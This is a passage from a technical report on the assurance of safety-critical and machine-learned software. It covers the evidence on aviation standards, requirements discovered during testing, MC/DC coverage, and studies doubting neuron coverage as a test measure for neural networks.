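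These favourable reports come from companies that adopted the methods and, in Moy and Ledinot's article, partly from people who develop the tools. A forum post, *please measure verification burden*, describes project managers' knowledge of the human effort involved at proof companies as "unprincipled anecdotes and massive confidence intervals on napkins". SHOLIS is an exception, but it is a single project from the 1990s.

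### Does the effort make software safer?

Graydon and Holloway organised a workshop in 2014 on how to test whether software safety standards work, and concluded that there was little compelling evidence either way. DO-178C, for example, requires developers to review requirements and reach a given level of test coverage, but none of its objectives directly measures how much the software contributes to safety, or even how correct it is. They consider accepting software because it conforms to such a standard to be an experiment, which is unplanned if nobody collects the data needed to learn from it.

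There is no agreement on what a safety standard should achieve. It might limit the uncertainty about a program's behaviour, or prevent particular mistakes that have caused accidents. It might also keep incompetent developers out of the market, or give certifiers leverage to insist on a safer design. Several people at the workshop thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. If they are right, most of the benefit comes from the effect on weaker teams, and a study of leading manufacturers would miss it.

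The usual reply is that aviation has an excellent record. In a paper revised in about 2012, Rushby wrote that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error. He added that disoriented pilots flying sound aircraft into the ground once accounted for half of all aviation deaths, and that warning systems made possible by software had largely eliminated such accidents.

Graydon and Holloway find the argument from history unconvincing because careful companies may both follow the standard and build safe software, in which case their care would explain the record. Nobody has measured the correlation, and measuring it would be hard because serious accidents are so rare and assessors vary in how strictly they apply the rules. Rushby thinks the standard seems effective, but concedes that "it is not known exactly how well it works, nor why". He gives some of the credit to thorough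 accident investigations, slow changes in aircraft design and the safety culture of long-established companies.

He also doubts that level A software is as good as the absence of crashes suggests. Software had played a part in one accident with serious injuries and in several incidents, on systems that had flown far less than 10<sup>9</sup> hours. Rushby therefore suggests that the real failure rate may be around 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour or worse. If system testing ensures that imperfect software fails at a rate of no more than about 10<sup>−3</sup>, his formula from the previous section gives

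P(imperfect) ≈ 10<sup>−7</sup> / 10<sup>−3</sup> = 10<sup>−4</sup>

Level A would then leave about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the software is imperfect. Both inputs are rough guesses, but the calculation shows how much of the good record could come from system testing that developers claim no credit for under DO-178B.

The record has since worsened. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The software behaved as its designers had specified, so the crashes are compatible with Moy and Ledinot's narrower claim that no deaths since 1992 had resulted from faulty *implementation* of software requirements. A standard can be good at making code match its requirements and still fail to prevent dangerous requirements.

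The FAA survey also suggests that requirements are the weaker point. Of the respondents, 28% had worked on a DO-178B-compliant system with a software-related error that led to a service bulletin or an airworthiness directive. They named 146 causes, of which 69 were in the requirements, 32 in the design and 35 in the code. Rushby attributes essentially all flight software failures to requirements and none to programming, based on incident reports and anecdotal evidence. The survey's 35 coding errors suggest that he overstates this, although respondents were answering from memory. Among those who had never worked on a system with such an error, only 37% thought that DO-178B had contributed in a major way to preventing one.

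Researchers could compare how many dangerous faults are found in service in software developed to different levels, as McDermid proposed at the 2014 workshop. That would show whether the extra effort at level A makes software any safer than level C does. But the comparison would require defect records that companies are reluctant to release, for fear of helping competitors or inviting lawsuits.

### Learned components

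There is less evidence about current practice for machine-learned components. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) surveyed developers of systems that act with little or no human control. The survey ran from April to June 2019, and only 12% of the 58 autonomous components that respondents described used machine learning. Most relied on hand-written rules, planning programs or statistical methods. The survey therefore shows how developers verified autonomous systems in general, shortly before the aviation committee published its concerns about machine learning.

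The team invited contacts, mailing lists and more than 300 authors of research papers, and 110 people went beyond the opening questions. Space was the largest field, at 40%, followed by aviation at 16%. Respondents could skip questions, and only 36 said which qualities they had verified and validated:

| Quality | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Performance | 83% |
| Correctness | 78% |
| Robustness | 61% |
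| Safety | 56% |
| Security | 11% |

The safety figure is low for systems of this kind. Of the 97 people who answered an earlier question about criticality, 45% said a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, and another 39% said it could be major. The two groups of respondents are not identical, so the gap is only suggestive, but those who skipped safety were probably not all working on harmless systems.

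Of 41 respondents, 24% said that their system had gone through certification. Those who named a standard mentioned NASA's, a security guide or an internal one, and none mentioned DO-178C. Most of these developers were therefore deciding for themselves how much verification was enough. Of the 32 who answered whether they had specifically verified the autonomous functions, 56% said yes, 22% said no, and the rest said the question did not apply. Twenty-eight percent reported bugs specific to those functions, and the reasons they gave included overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely to do well on new ones.

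Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating the survey to see how practice has changed. Their published results do not include how much effort went into data, training and testing, and none of the other studies discussed here gives that breakdown for a learned component. Anyone who measures this will have to decide what counts as verification. When the runway-detector team checked a sample of labels from each batch of images, it was both preparing and verifying training data. Counting such work as development would make the verification share look small, even on a project that spent most of its money making sure the data were right.

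## What happens when requirements are discovered during testing?

When a test exposes a missing requirement, engineers have to write it down, change the product to meet it and test again. In hand-written software, they can often confine the change to a few lines and repeat only the tests those lines affect. With a trained model, they usually have to collect data, retrain and repeat every test, and they can't be sure the new model will meet the requirement.

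### Why nobody can write the rule

A programmer writing a rule for detecting pedestrians would have to state it in terms of the program's input, a grid of brightness values. A person in a dark coat at 60 metres may be a grey smudge 20 pixels high. The same person in a yellow raincoat at 3 metres fills the picture, and a person pictured in an advertisement on a bus is not a pedestrian at all. Nobody can write down a pattern of pixel values that fits all pedestrians and nothing else. People recognise pedestrians easily but cannot say how, so they give the program examples.

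*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) points out that verification still needs a specification. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that tools for specifying and verifying simpler learned systems are of limited use for perception, because the properties that human perception relies on are hard to define formally. Mathematical proof needs a specification too. A tool might prove that a model's output never exceeds some number, but it cannot prove that the model detects every pedestrian until someone defines "pedestrian".

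*Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* (Neogi, 2024), a NASA presentation to the FAA, lists as an open question whether engineers could extract a usable specification from a dataset. One obstacle is that a dataset contains the right answers only for the pictures in it, so two models that give the same answers for all of those pictures can still give different answers for a new one.

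### What a team can fix in advance

A team can write much of a specification before collecting any images, including the task, the operating conditions, the permitted error rate and what the system should do with each answer.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to derive an error limit for a component that detects No Entry signs at airports and warns the crew. The safety assessment allows the component to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. As the aircraft approaches, the component examines 12 pictures, a number that depends on taxi speed, braking and the pilot's reaction time. It confirms the sign if the model finds it in at least 6 of them, so it misses the sign if the model fails on 7 or more. If the model misses each picture with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

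P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, *i*) · *p*<sup>*i*</sup> · (1 − *p*)<sup>12 − *i*</sup>, summed from *i* = 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* pictures out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. A model that misses one picture in ten can therefore be good enough for this job.

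The calculation holds only if the misses are independent, but snow on a sign appears in all 12 pictures of it. Suppose 1 sign in 1,000 has snow on it, and the model misses every picture of such a sign but only 5% of other pictures. Its average miss rate is 5.1%, well below the 10% limit. Yet it misses at least 1 sign in 1,000, five times the permitted rate. The team can set the 10% limit at the start of the project, but it may learn about the snow only from a test.

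### What only testing reveals

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, tested an automatic braking system in a driving simulator. When a learned detector found a pedestrian, a hand-written rule applied the brakes. The main requirement, that the car shall avoid collisions with pedestrians, seemed clear. The team varied the pedestrian's size, clothing, distance and direction, as well as the weather.

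With weather and clothing held constant, the detector found adults fairly reliably but consistently failed to find children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. In 50% fog, it missed every child and found some adults late. The vehicle also braked late for at least one brightly dressed adult. The original requirement didn't specify pedestrian size, fog density, or how much unnecessary braking passengers should tolerate. The limit on unnecessary braking became important when the team made the detector more sensitive.

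Bennaceur and colleagues analyse such failures with a formula from requirements engineering:

*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*

If the assumptions *D* about the surroundings hold and the system behaves as its specification *S* prescribes, then the requirement *R* is met. For a learned system, the training data and the model can be counted as part of *S*. A failure shows that at least one of *D*, *S* and *R* is wrong, and the team has to work out which.

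### One trip round the loop

Suppose the sign reader from the earlier sections misses 30 of 100 wet signs at dusk. Its requirement covers "daylight and clear weather". The rain has stopped and the sun is on the horizon, so it isn't clear whether the requirement applies to these signs.

The team starts by looking at the 30 pictures and at the training data. What it finds determines what it has to change:

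| Finding | Fault lies in | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Some labels mark a sign's reflection in a puddle and not the sign | Labels | Correct the labels and the instructions to the labellers |
| The training set has wet signs at noon and dry signs at dusk, but no wet signs at dusk | Data | Require the combination, then collect and label pictures of it |
| The training set has plenty of wet signs at dusk | Model | Try higher resolution, a larger network or different training |
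| Nobody decided whether dusk counts as daylight | Requirement | Ask pilots and safety engineers, then rewrite the operating conditions |

A gap found during testing can require several changes. If pilots say they need the sign reader most at dusk, the team rewrites the operating conditions to include wet signs at dusk and adds a matching data requirement. It then collects and labels pictures of these signs at several airports, retrains the model and runs all the tests again, first on the training computers and then on the aircraft's computer. Any of these tests may reveal another gap.

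The team could instead exclude wet signs at dusk from the operating conditions, but then the pilots or another component would have to notice when it is dusk and the signs are wet, and stop relying on the reader. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, warn that weak model performance can force changes to the operating environment defined for the whole system, which may affect its requirements, safety assessment and architecture. A team could also pass any test by declaring its failures out of scope, so somebody other than the model's developers should approve the exclusion.

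Bennaceur and colleagues tried several repairs on their braking system:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger detector | Mean average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Retraining with 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures remained |
| Retraining with 1,000 labelled children | Collisions in the failing scenarios fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
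| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

The paper attributes the larger detector's late braking to its processing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds per picture. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra time. The success with 1,000 children is also uncertain, because there were few runs and the new training pictures came from the same simulator as the tests, whereas the original ones were photographs. The detector may partly have learned how the simulator draws children. Still, the experiment shows that fixing one problem can worsen another, since a version with a changed architecture and thresholds missed fewer children but braked more often when it didn't need to.

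### Why earlier test results lapse

If engineers lower the limit in the speed rule from 30 knots to 25, the program behaves differently only at speeds above 25 and up to 30. A reviewer can see this from the code, and the earlier tests at 20 and 50 knots remain valid.

A toy model shows why retraining is different. It computes a score from two measurements of a picture and reports a sign if the score is at least 1:

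score = *w*₁ × contrast + *w*₂ × redness

At first both weights are 1. A wet sign at dusk has contrast 0.2 and redness 0.6, so it scores 0.8 and the model misses it. Retraining raises *w*₂ to 1.5, so the sign now scores 1.1 and the model detects it. But a red fuel truck at noon, with contrast 0.3 and redness 0.5, goes from 0.8 to 1.05, and the model now mistakes it for a sign, although nobody intended to change how the model handles trucks or noon scenes.

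With two weights, an engineer could work out which pictures the change affects. A real image model can have millions, and retraining may change nearly all of them. The old results describe the model before retraining, and no one can tell from the weights which results still hold. Neogi therefore says that learned components need re-evaluation as they evolve. Even an unchanged model can need new checks. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance calls for an impact analysis whenever the hardware or software that runs the model changes.

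Running stored pictures through the new model takes little effort, but repeating a test that needs an aircraft, a wet taxiway and the right 20 minutes of the evening is expensive. Reusing stored pictures also weakens the test as statistical evidence, because a team that keeps repairing failures on the same pictures gradually fits the model to them.

Some repairs avoid retraining. If the team lowers the toy model's threshold from 1 to 0.8 without changing the weights, the model may report more signs but not fewer, and the team can recalculate the old results from the stored scores. The gentle braking in Bennaceur and colleagues' system did not change the detector, so tests of the detector alone would remain valid and only tests of the braking would need repeating.

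### Ways of writing the requirements

A team can write requirements for the training data. Agogino and colleagues reason that if a component must show a certain behaviour, its training data must contain enough valid examples of it. For the sign reader, a data requirement might ask for 2,000 pictures of wet signs at dusk from at least 20 airports. Engineers can check this before training starts, and later with measures of data coverage. But a dataset can satisfy the requirement and still produce a model that misses wet signs.

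Separate performance requirements for each subgroup can reveal failures that an overall requirement misses. Suppose that 5% of the pedestrians in a test are children, and that a detector finds 99% of the adults and none of the children. It finds 94% of pedestrians overall, which looks acceptable. A requirement to find at least 90% of adults and 90% of children would catch this failure. However, someone must first think of the subgroup, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Four kinds of weather, four times of day and three airports make 48 groups, each of which needs enough test pictures.

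Neither approach specifies how much fog or frost the component has to tolerate. Hu and colleagues base that limit on human vision. If a change to a picture doesn't affect people's answers, they say, it shouldn't affect the model's. They began with a checklist of hazards to computer vision and 50 standard ways of altering a picture. They judged 45 of the alterations relevant to safety and studied eight, including frost, blur, noise and changes of brightness.

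About 2,000 people saw original and altered pictures for a fifth of a second each and said whether they showed a car. The researchers measured each alteration on a scale from 0 to 1:

Δ = 1 − VIF

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is a standard estimate of how much of the original picture's information remains after a change. The researchers set Δ to 0 for changes that people could not see or that improved the picture. For each type of change, they then found the value of Δ at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. For frost it was 0.84, so the model must be at least as accurate on pictures with frost up to Δ = 0.84 as on the originals. Engineers can test this requirement automatically. Another version requires the model to give the same answers before and after the change, which is easier to check because it needs no correct labels.

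None of the 13 image models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. This sounds worse than it is. On noisy pictures, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used model, fell by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.61. It failed because the test could not rule out a drop of up to 1.5 points:

0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 ≈ 1.45

Other failures were clear, such as one model's accuracy falling from 99.4% to 91.3% under changes of contrast that people tolerate. Developers had not trained these models for the full range of changes that people tolerate, so the result is better evidence of existing training practice than of what models can achieve.

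The method is a useful but incomplete way to write requirements. It compares a model's results on clear and altered pictures, so a model that is wrong about most clear pictures can pass if it is equally wrong about frosty ones. The requirements also need a separate limit on errors. The eight alterations don't include snow that hides part of a sign, and the experiment applied them one at a time. Thresholds for one camera also don't apply to another. For a set of low-resolution pictures, the frost threshold was 0.61. Pilots can look at a sign for several seconds, so a threshold based on very short glances may let the model perform worse than a pilot can.

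### What practitioners report

In 2025, Saeeda and Abraham interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers who work on perception systems for vehicles for *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026). They conclude that as teams retrain models, the written requirements drift away from what the models do, and that a backlog of checks builds up when software updates arrive faster than teams can validate them. They call the accumulated gaps "requirements debt".

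Some of this debt has causes other than machine learning. The interviewees also described new sensors, new customer demands and safety tests that increasingly differ between countries, all of which would disrupt a hand-written system too. The researchers chose interviewees to cover a variety of roles rather than at random, so the study can identify problems but can't show how common they are.

Two earlier interview studies recruited from the Swedish car industry, as Saeeda and Abraham largely did, so their participants, too, may not be typical of companies that make avionics or medical devices. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) is based on seven group interviews with 19 experts from five companies, and *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) is based on group interviews and a workshop. Both examined how requirements for a driving function relate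 to requirements for data and labels.

*How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 126 studies published up to July 2023. The most common challenges included writing the specification, explaining what models do, and bridging the gap between machine-learning engineers and users. The review also warns that data scientists now often write the high-level requirements and may put data quality ahead of what users need. The challenges researchers write about most may differ from those that delay projects.

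*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a "specification bottleneck": safety requirements are rarely complete at the outset because they are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unwritten expectations. The paper proposes using large AI models to draft formal requirements from this material, with consistency checks and human review. It warns that a draft can be a valid formula and still omit an important exception. Drafting requirements this way could save time and find forgotten rules, but it is less likely to uncover a condition that no document mentions, such as wet signs at dusk.

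### Whether late discovery is new

Conventional projects also discover requirements during testing. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, studied 463 problem reports from the testing of NASA's twin Mars Exploration Rovers. Engineers resolved 218 of them by changing the flight software, and 46 of those (21%) involved missing or incomplete requirements. In one case, engineers learned from the tests that a component had to wait for a motor to finish its first movement.

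Engineers also discovered requirements after launch. *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that 25 of 189 highly critical problems on seven other spacecraft involved new requirements or misunderstandings of existing ones. One spacecraft lost track of its position when debris temporarily blinded it, and engineers added requirements for handling similar events. Spacecraft are unusual designs that fly into unfamiliar conditions, so these proportions may be higher than for a new version of an existing airliner.

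Aviation standards allow for late discovery too. DO-178C recognises derived requirements, which come from design decisions and don't trace directly to a higher-level requirement. For example, designers who decide to queue incoming pictures may need a rule for discarding old ones. Agogino and colleagues explain that engineers must analyse how derived requirements affect safety. They also say that moving back and forth between system requirements and component development is not unique to machine learning. The V-shaped diagram makes conventional development look more orderly than it is, and critics of machine learning sometimes compare real machine-learning projects with the diagram rather than with real conventional projects.

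The difference is partly one of degree. People choose machine learning for the tasks they find hardest to specify, so they should expect to discover more requirements during testing. None of these studies measures how many more.

Engineers also have to implement a new requirement differently in a learned component. Once the rover engineers knew that a component had to wait for the motor, they could write that behaviour into the software, and a reviewer could confirm that it was there. Engineers can't write "recognise wet signs at dusk" into a model's weights, so they have to supply examples and test the result. In Bennaceur and colleagues' experiment, 50 examples had almost no effect and 1,000 seemed to work, but no one could have calculated the necessary number beforehand. Because engineers can't trace a requirement to particular weights, they have to rely on tests to show that the model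 meets the new requirement and still meets the old ones.

### What this does to a verification budget

Let *F* be the cost of a full round of testing, and suppose that testing reveals *k* new requirements. If each change to conventional software means repeating a fraction *r* of the tests, and each change to a learned model means repeating all of them, the costs are

conventional: *F* × (1 + *rk*)

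learned: *F* × (1 + *k*)

With eight discoveries and *r* = 5%, the conventional project spends 1.4*F* and the learned one 9*F*. These numbers are invented and leave out the cost of new data, but they show why a budget based on experience with conventional software can be far too low. The manager of the learned project also doesn't know *k* in advance, or how many attempts each repair will take.

A team can reduce the cost by handling discoveries in batches. If it groups the eight discoveries into two rounds of retraining, it spends 3*F. It can also run cheap tests on stored or simulated pictures after every change, and test on an aircraft only the models that pass. In medicine, regulators let manufacturers agree some kinds of change with them in advance, which reduces the cost of approval but not of testing.

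Lutz and Mikulski advise projects to plan for requirements work throughout a system's life. For a learned component, the budget should cover several rounds of data collection, labelling and full retesting. Neogi suggests using machine learning only where it is necessary, and starting with functions that have clear requirements, checkable answers and a way to intervene when an answer is wrong. Before training starts, the team should decide how many rounds it can afford and what smaller job the component will do if it still fails after the last round.

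## Can code coverage measure how well a neural network has been tested?

Code coverage cannot measure how well tests exercise what a neural network has learned, because a single input can run every line of the network's code. Researchers have proposed counting the neurons that tests activate instead, but in most independent experiments, tests that scored higher on this measure did not find more faults. Code coverage is still worth measuring in the ordinary software around the model.

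### What engineers learn from untested code

Engineers measure structural coverage after running the tests derived from the requirements. A tool records which parts of the program ran, and the engineers investigate the parts that did not. Suppose no test of the sign reader runs the block of code that discards old pictures when too many are waiting. If a requirement covers this behavior, the team writes the missing test. If a programmer added the block to keep the queue from overflowing but told no one, the team has to add the missing requirement before it can test the code properly. If the block is left over from an earlier product and meets no current requirement, the team should remove it.

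Hayhurst and colleagues stress that coverage is a measure, not a testing method. A test written from the code just to make an untested block run would raise the coverage score without showing that the block does what it should.

### Statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC

Suppose the sign reader must give no reading when it is dark and the aircraft's taxi light is off, or when the camera is faulty. The programmer writes:

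`if (dark and unlit) or faulty then valid := false`

The expression after "if" is a decision with three conditions: A (dark), B (unlit) and C (faulty). One test with all three true runs the whole statement, which achieves statement coverage. A second test with all three false makes the decision false, which completes decision coverage. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", although the reader would then go silent every night, even with the light on.

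MC/DC would expose that mistake. It requires an independence pair for each condition: two tests that differ only in that condition and have different outcomes. Lee and Nam (2025), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test Cases*, give the strict definition. Tests *x* and *y* are an independence pair for condition *i* of a decision *F* if

*x*<sub>*i*</sub> ≠ *y*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*<sub>*j*</sub> = *y*<sub>*j*</sub> for every other condition *j*, and *F*(*x*) ≠ *F*(*y*)

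Four tests are enough for the sign reader's rule:

| Test | A | B | C | (A and B) or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | True |
| 2 | False | True | False | False |
| 3 | True | False | False | False |
| 4 | True | False | True | True |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Trying every combination would take eight tests. The mistyped rule would fail tests 2 and 3.

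A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, and 2<sup>*n*</sup> to try every combination. Hayhurst and colleagues report 20,256 decisions in level A software from five avionics units. Two of those decisions had 36 conditions or more. At 100 tests per second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years, whereas MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests. But 81% of the decisions had a single condition, and for those MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage.

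The strict definition fails when a condition appears twice, as in "(A and B) or (A and C)", because no test can change one A without changing the other. Engineers use a looser definition in those cases. According to Lee and Nam, 99.7% of the avionics decisions don't have this problem.

### One picture can cover the whole network

The code for a typical layer of a network looks roughly like this:

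```
for each neuron j
    sum := b[j]
    for each input i
        sum := sum + w[j,i] * x[i]
    if sum < 0 then sum := 0
    y[j] := sum
```

Processing any single picture runs every line of the code. Both loops repeat and then stop, so their conditions come out both true and false. The "if" checks whether a neuron's sum is negative, a neuron being one of the small units of arithmetic described earlier. In a layer of several hundred neurons, some sums will almost certainly be negative and others positive, so the "if" comes out both ways too. Each decision has only one condition, so the same picture is also enough for MC/DC. This would very probably be true even if all the trained weights were replaced with random numbers.

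In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks, including image classifiers, malware detectors and networks that steer cars. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of every network's code, and a single input was enough for most of them. This measurement is coarse because they counted lines of Python, which leave most of the arithmetic to libraries. But Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and avionics manufacturers, also report that one test case can give 100% structural coverage of a network.

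The toy model in the previous section began to mistake red trucks for signs after retraining. Code coverage should help expose unintended functions like this, but no line of code is responsible for this one. The weights are data that the code reads, and the same lines process both signs and trucks.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test:

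neuron coverage = (neurons with output > *t* for at least one test) / (all neurons)

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as the neural-network variant of statement coverage. It is based on the idea that each neuron tends to respond to a particular feature of the input, so a neuron that never activates during the tests may belong to a rule that has not been tested. The ten inputs that ran all the code activated at most 33.1% of the neurons in any network, and no more than 1.5% in the three largest image classifiers. Neuron coverage therefore distinguishes small test sets from large ones, which code coverage could not do.

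In 2018 Ma and colleagues added a set of finer measures, known as DeepGauge. Most of them compare a neuron's outputs in testing with its range of outputs on the training data. For example, a layer might have two neurons, P and Q. On the training pictures, P's outputs ranged from 0 to 8 and Q's from 0 to 4. Three test pictures give outputs of 3, 7 and 9 for P, and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 for Q.

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
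|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 1 | Neurons whose output exceeds 1 at least once | 1 of 2 |
| *k*-multisection coverage, *k* = 4 | Quarters of each training range that some output falls in | 3 of 8 |
| Boundary coverage | Regions below and above each training range that some output reaches | 1 of 4 |
| Strong activation coverage | Only the regions above each training range | 1 of 2 |
| Top-*k* coverage, *k* = 1 | Neurons that have the highest output in their layer at least once | 1 of 2 |

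The same three pictures can score from 25% to 50%, and a measure's settings affect the score as much as the choice of measure. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, applied these measures to language models. One collection of test texts covered, on average, 97% of Llama 2's neurons at a threshold of 0.25, 60% at 0.5 and 37% at 0.75. A standard could not just require "90% neuron coverage", because developers could meet it by lowering the threshold.

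Sun, Huang and colleagues adapted MC/DC in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). In their sign-sign coverage, a neuron in one layer plays the part of a condition, and a neuron in the next layer plays the part of the decision. Testers look for two inputs between which the first neuron changes sign, the others in its layer keep theirs, and the second neuron changes sign as well. For example, let

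*b* = max(0, *a*₁) − max(0, *a*₂) − 1

One picture gives *a*₁ = 2 and *a*₂ = −1, so *b* = 1. Another gives *a*₁ = −1 and *a*₂ = −3, so *b* = −1. Between the two pictures, *a*₁ and *b* change sign but *a*₂ does not, so the pictures cover the pair (*a*₁, *b*).

Two neighbouring layers with 1,000 neurons each have a million such neuron pairs between them, and a tool may have to compare every test with every other to find which pairs they cover. Sun and colleagues report that tests generated to raise their coverage measures exposed undesired behaviour, but the larger comparisons since then have left out sign-sign coverage because it takes too much computation.

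### Do higher scores mean better tests?

DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues' tool, found thousands of errors. In one, a steering network correctly turned left on one picture but turned right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. The tool searched both for inputs on which several similar networks disagreed and for inputs that activated inactive neurons, which increases neuron coverage. In three experiments on handwritten digits, adding the search for inactive neurons reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. It also made the generated pictures more varied, which Pei and colleagues consider more valuable because many disagreements can have the same cause. That preference is reasonable, but the number of errors found is not evidence for neuron coverage.

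*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) raised a similar doubt about the whole family of measures. Many experiments used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. In a preliminary exploration, the paper found such examples throughout the finely divided space that the measures define, while natural inputs were very sparse there. It concluded that earlier experiments probably found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, not because they achieved high coverage.

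The early experiments had a simpler flaw as well. Researchers added adversarial examples to a test set, saw coverage rise and concluded that the measure responded to faults. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, pointed out that a bigger test set might raise coverage whatever it contained. They started with 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and measured *k*-multisection coverage in an image classifier called ResNet-20:

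| Test set | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary pictures | 58.53% |
| The same, plus 5,000 adversarial pictures | 63.83% |
| The same, plus 5,000 more ordinary pictures | 64.50% |

The ordinary pictures raised coverage slightly more than the adversarial ones. Chen and colleagues then created hundreds of test sets with different proportions of adversarial examples, holding the size of the sets fixed at 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs. They did this for nine combinations of network and dataset, covering photographs, handwritten digits, driving scenes and speech. In general, none of the five neuron measures had even a moderate positive correlation with the share of inputs that the network got wrong, although strong activation coverage did best.

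Surprise coverage, a different kind of measure, did better. It compares the pattern of neuron outputs for each test input with the patterns for the training data, and measures how wide a range of differences the tests span. One version had a moderate to very strong correlation with errors on more than half of the nine combinations. But the measure needs an upper limit on these differences, because a picture of an apple would differ greatly from the training data of a network that reads signs without being a useful test of it. Chen and colleagues found no guidance on how to set that limit.

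In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tried to raise neuron coverage by adding a term to test generation that favoured activating more neurons. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the network's outputs toward a few answers. This is a worse result for neuron coverage than a weak correlation, because a measure used as a target has to improve the tests. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) also describes earlier work by Yan and colleagues that doubted the usefulness of these measures and found a coverage-driven method less effective at testing.

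### Newer measures and newer models

In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed a measure called NLC, which has no thresholds to set. It adds up how much the neurons in each layer vary, and how much they vary together, across the test set. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) criticised it in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, so that the variance is 100. Two more tests give +5 and −5, and the variance falls to

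(100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5

The team's score has dropped even though it has done more testing. Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same pictures 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so it doesn't show when to stop testing.

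Kim and colleagues also made 101 deliberately defective versions of an image classifier. The original test pictures exposed 44 of them, and slightly altered pictures that had not changed the original network's answers exposed 46. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that such altered pictures make a weaker test set. A difference of two is too small to show that they make a stronger one, but it undermines the assumption and therefore part of the evidence for NLC.

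Ren and colleagues' October 2026 study of language models separates the effect of errors on coverage from the effect of novelty better than most studies do. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each, one with a small change that didn't change the model's answer (such as "How" to "Htow") and one with a similar change that made the answer wrong (such as "medicine" to "medicwne"). They added each set of copies to the originals and compared the rise in coverage. Averaged over all the coverage measures and types of model, the copies that caused errors raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the harmless ones.

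The results varied around the average. On GPT-type models, harmless copies raised strong activation coverage by 21.8 points and harmful ones by 22.6. For neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75, the figures were 1.9 and 4.1. Several of the small differences were statistically significant, so the measures respond to errors, but too weakly for a tester to rely on. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and none of the models was a safety-critical component.

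### What defenders can still claim

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, gives the main rationale for these measures, which is that neuron states that ordinary inputs rarely produce are more likely to be associated with errors on unfamiliar inputs and so should be tested separately. Ren and colleagues' results partly support using the measures to check for variety. Coverage rose as expected with a wider spread of texts in 26 of 33 settings, and with a better balance of categories in 30 of 33. Using coverage to guide test generation also produced 3% to 5% more adversarial examples.

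Kim and colleagues criticize NLC, but they also think researchers have often judged coverage by the wrong standard. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug may cover very little of the program, and a thorough set of tests may cover nearly all of it without triggering any bug. Kim and colleagues would prefer researchers to evaluate coverage measures on a wider range of faults than adversarial examples alone, including the mistakes developers make in building and training networks.

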